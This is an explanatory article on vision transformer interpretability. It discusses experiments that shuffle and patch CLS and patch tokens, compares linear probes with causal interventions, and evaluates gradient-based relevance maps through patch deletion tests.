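The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the title, which claims that the early information "is not used". Suppose a zebra image's patch tokens continue through the network with a piano image's CLS token, which gives "piano" a lead of 1 over "zebra". The residual stream carries that lead forward unless a later layer cancels it. If the later layers add 8 in favour of "zebra", then "zebra" still wins by 7. With the zebra image's own CLS token, which favours "zebra" by 1, it would win by 9. Swapping the token therefore changes the final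 lead by 2 without changing the label or the accuracy.

Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a token that contributes nothing from one that contributes little. Measuring the change in the final logits would reveal smaller contributions. The shuffle does show that class evidence from the wrong image rarely changes the answer unless it enters in the last layers. This result fits the earlier experiment in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, in which a ViT-B/16 lost only 5.6 percentage points of accuracy when the CLS token first joined the patch tokens at layer 12.

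### How the CLS token recovers

In February 2026, the same researcher tested how quickly the label becomes readable again as the shuffled CLS tokens move through the network. The test used the same ViT-B/16 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes. The researcher trained a probe for each layer on normal CLS tokens, shuffled the tokens at one layer, and then tested all the probes.

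At the shuffled layer, probe accuracy fell close to chance. In the last layers it recovered almost at once, even when the shuffle was just one layer earlier. The earliest layers were also relatively unaffected, perhaps because their probes were less accurate to begin with. In the middle of the network, a shuffle several layers earlier still reduced probe accuracy. Middle CLS tokens therefore get some of their readable label information from the CLS tokens in earlier layers.

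Part of the drop may come from information left over from the other image's token. The probes were trained on unshuffled tokens, so leftover evidence for "piano" could cause errors even if the patch tokens had already added evidence for "zebra". Either way, the drop requires label information to persist in the CLS token from one layer to the next.

A second experiment measured how much class information a single layer can extract from its patch tokens with a replacement CLS token. It covered the last four layers of DINOv2-B, numbered 8 to 11 counting from 0, and had these steps:

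1. Run the network normally and save the tokens that enter the chosen layer.
2. Replace the CLS token with one drawn at random from a learned distribution.
3. Pass all the tokens through that one layer.
4. Decode the class from the resulting CLS token with a small trained MLP.

The drawn token contains nothing about the image, so any class information in the result must come from the patch tokens. At the lower of the four layers, drawn tokens gave substantially higher accuracy than the model's own CLS tokens. At the higher layers, the model's own tokens did as well as the drawn ones and sometimes better.

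The tokens were drawn at random, but from a distribution that the researcher had trained for this task. The model's own CLS tokens were left unchanged, so the drawn tokens had an advantage. Training could find tokens whose queries suit ImageNet classes, while DINOv2 had learned without labels. The result shows that the patch tokens already hold class information that the model's own CLS token does not collect well at that depth, but it does not show that the CLS token has no class information.

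A variant of the experiment added the drawn token to the sequence but kept the model's own CLS token, so attention could use both the CLS token and the patches. Accuracy was almost the same as when the CLS token was replaced, and if anything slightly lower. Most of the class information in the CLS token at these layers therefore seems to be available from the patches too.

Both posts are informal and unreviewed, and their results are preliminary. In the DINOv2 experiment, accuracy was still improving during training. The researcher also initialised the other layers' training with weights from layer 10, which helped the early layers and hurt layer 11. This favours early readouts, but it affects both the model's own CLS tokens and the drawn ones.

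### Late collection or gradual accumulation

Based on the January results, the researcher proposed that a ViT mainly builds "expressive" patch tokens, which separate the classes so well that the last layers can copy the answer from them into almost any CLS token. The label information that probes find in early CLS tokens would then indicate what the patch tokens contain. Early CLS tokens might still help the computation in other ways.

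In the rival account, the CLS token gradually accumulates class evidence while the patch tokens keep a redundant copy. If a shuffle destroys the accumulated evidence, the last layers restore it from the patch tokens. Both accounts predict that early shuffles leave accuracy intact. The slow recovery in the middle layers favours some accumulation, but the success of drawn tokens shows that the patch tokens can supply the class information in late layers without earlier accumulation in the CLS token.

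CLIP ViT-L/14 provides separate evidence that what the CLS token collects from the patches in the last layers affects the output. A few of the model's patch tokens attract a large share of the attention. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that replacing these with nearby ordinary tokens in the final layers, without retraining, raised from 35.3% to 37.5% the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the correct image first. This result doesn't rule out useful accumulation in earlier layers.

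A more direct comparison would stop the CLS token from collecting new information about the image after a chosen block, such as block 8. Replacing its later attention updates with their averages over many images would do this while keeping the token close to its usual range. If the network still classified well, the information collected by block 8 would be enough for the later layers and head. If accuracy collapsed, they would need more than the label information that probes find at that block.

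### Exchanging tokens in a network that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) apply both kinds of test to patch tokens as well as the CLS token. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an artificial grid, with one class for each number from 1 to 10. Each shape is either a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three, so no patch is partly covered. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

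Their method, activation patching, copies a token from one run into another at the same layer and position, then lets the second run continue. In the main example, one image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. The researchers tracked the difference between the logits for "2" and "1":

| Copied token | Source image | Receiving image | Change in the count | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
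| Object B | A and B | A only | 1 to 2 | early layers |
| Empty patches at B's position | A only | A and B | 2 to 1 | early layers |
| Object A | A and B | A only | 1 to 2 | middle layers |
| Object A | A only | A and B | 2 to 1 | middle layers |
| CLS token | A and B | A only | 1 to 2 | final layers |
| CLS token | A only | A and B | 2 to 1 | final layers |

The results for object A are the most surprising. A looks the same and is in the same place in both images, so copying its token doesn't visibly add or remove anything. But in the middle layers, the token already contains information about the rest of the image, and the network uses it.

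Linear probes for the total count give different results from copying tokens. In the middle layers, the probes decode the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token does not change the answer. The probes are much less accurate on object tokens in these layers, although copying those tokens does change the answer. In the final layers, the probes also exceed 90% accuracy on object tokens, but copying these tokens no longer has an effect.

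The low probe accuracy in the middle layers may be partly due to the small sample. Each probe trains on one token of a given kind from each of 750 images, out of a dataset of 1,000. This gives it fewer training examples than the token has dimensions, and a probe with more data might do better.

The probe also tests for the exact total, whereas an object token may contain only part of it. Experiments with more objects support this. In one, the source image had a rectangle and three squares, and the receiving image had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token raised the count from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0). Copying one square's token as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7. But copying the tokens of the rectangle and any two squares never produced the full count of 4.

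Some of the late results follow from the architecture. After the last block, copying the CLS token must reproduce the source image's answer, and copying a patch token cannot change the answer. In slightly earlier blocks, background tokens also hold the count, so exchanging one object's tokens leaves the original count in most of the other tokens. This redundancy could hide an effect, because an object token that has no effect on its own could still affect the answer as part of a group. Exchanging all 49 patch tokens at once would test this.

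Huang and Chang suggest that attention reads from object tokens in the middle layers and that the CLS token's answer is settled near the end. They call this interpretation preliminary, and they confirmed the general pattern on 20 image pairs using one trained network. Counting also differs from ordinary classification because it requires combining information about several objects, whereas a single patch can sometimes be enough to identify a zebra. Still, the CLS results agree with the shuffling experiments on photographs.

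### A relevance map from attention gradients

For photographs, Vilas and colleagues tested which patches a ViT-B/32 needs by deleting them in order of importance. They did not take the order from the patches' own class-head readouts. Instead, they estimated how much each patch could help the CLS token recognize the class:

1. After each block $b$, apply the class head to the CLS token and calculate the cross-entropy loss $\ell^{\,b}$ for the class of interest.
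2. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the attention weight $\alpha^{b}_{hj}$ that the CLS token gives to patch $j$ in attention head $h$.
3. Reverse the sign, so that a patch gets a positive value if more attention to it would lower the loss.
4. Add the values over all blocks and attention heads.

The relevance of patch $j$ is then

$$R_j = -\sum_b \sum_h \frac{\partial \ell^{\,b}}{\partial \alpha^{b}_{hj}}$$

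Working out one term shows how the map differs from a patch readout. Let $y_j$ be the normalized patch token that enters block $b$, and let $M_h$ again be the matrix through which attention head $h$ writes to the CLS token. Leaving out the MLP layer, biases and final normalization, the term is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell^{\,b}}{\partial \alpha^{b}_{hj}} = \Big(w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)\cdot M_h\, y_j$$

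where $p_k$ is the probability that the CLS readout gives to class $k$. As in the earlier calculation, the patch counts through its contribution $M_h\, y_j$ rather than through $y_j$ itself. The gradient also subtracts from $w_c$ the average template of the classes that the CLS token currently favours.

In the earlier example, the patch token is (0, 5), the zebra template is (1, 0) and $M_h$ swaps the two coordinates. If the horse template is (0, 1) and both classes have a probability of 50%, the patch's relevance for "zebra" is +2.5, although its own readout is higher for "horse".

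The map shows the effect of giving a patch slightly more attention, not how much the patch contributes now. A patch can therefore score high even if it gets almost no attention from the CLS token. Vilas and colleagues see this as useful because comparing the map with the actual attention weights can show which helpful patches get little attention. The term in brackets approaches zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, so the formula gives little weight to blocks where the CLS readout is already confident. Most of the relevance comes from blocks where the readout is still uncertain or wrong.

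The researchers can calculate the map for any class, and for a single block or attention head. For the impala that the network labels as an ibex, they can show separately which patches would support each label.

### Deleting patches in order of relevance

To test the map, Vilas and colleagues deleted patch tokens step by step, measured the network's accuracy after each deletion, and calculated the area under each accuracy curve. With a good map, the area should be large when the least relevant patches are deleted first, because accuracy stays high for longer, and small when the most relevant are deleted first, because accuracy falls quickly. They compared the results with those of a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) that traces relevance through the whole network to its final output.

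| Order of deletion | Vilas and colleagues | Chefer and colleagues | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 83.63% | 84.54% | higher |
| Most relevant first | 41.28% | 39.29% | lower |

The older method did slightly better in both tests, by 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Vilas and colleagues describe the results as similar, and their map did significantly better than a random order in both tests. When the least relevant patches are removed first, the reported areas under the curve are larger than the network's accuracy on complete images, 81.71%. Accuracy must eventually fall as patches are removed, so these areas are probably rescaled or cover only part of the curve. They are more useful for comparing methods than as accuracies.

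These deletions are interventions, so they provide evidence that the network depends on the patches with high relevance, but they don't show which information in those patches it uses. Deleting a patch removes its edges, colours and texture along with any class information, and also changes the input to every other token. A patch could be essential because it helps make the class readable from neighbouring tokens, even if no later layer uses the class evidence in its own token.

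### Why probe accuracy did not identify the important patches

Vilas and colleagues repeated the deletion test with their linear probes, ordering the patches by how highly the probes ranked the correct class. The probes were more accurate than the class head in some inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the network needed.

This is an example of class information that can be decoded from a token without a matching effect on the output. A background patch may contain enough information for a probe to recognize the zebra, while the network gets the same information from the patches that show the zebra. Deleting the background patch then makes little difference to the output, however accurate the probe is.

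The comparison was between probes and the gradient map, which applies the class head to the CLS token and reaches the patches through the attention weights. The two methods use different classifiers, and probes measure a patch's content while the gradient map measures its possible contribution to the CLS token. Either difference could explain the result, so the comparison does not establish that class-head readouts of patches are better than probes at finding the important patches.

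Each position has a separately trained probe, so a high score may reflect a better probe rather than a more informative patch. The instructions for Vilas and colleagues' code describe training the probes one layer at a time but don't explain how the deletion test combines scores from different layers.

Repeating the deletions with the patches ordered by their own class-head scores would test the raw readout. The outcome could vary between networks. In an inverted classifier such as DeiT-S, deleting the lowest-scoring patches first would tend to remove the object. Shi and colleagues found a similar reversal with a different score in their masking experiment. The network depended most on the patches least similar to the CLS token.
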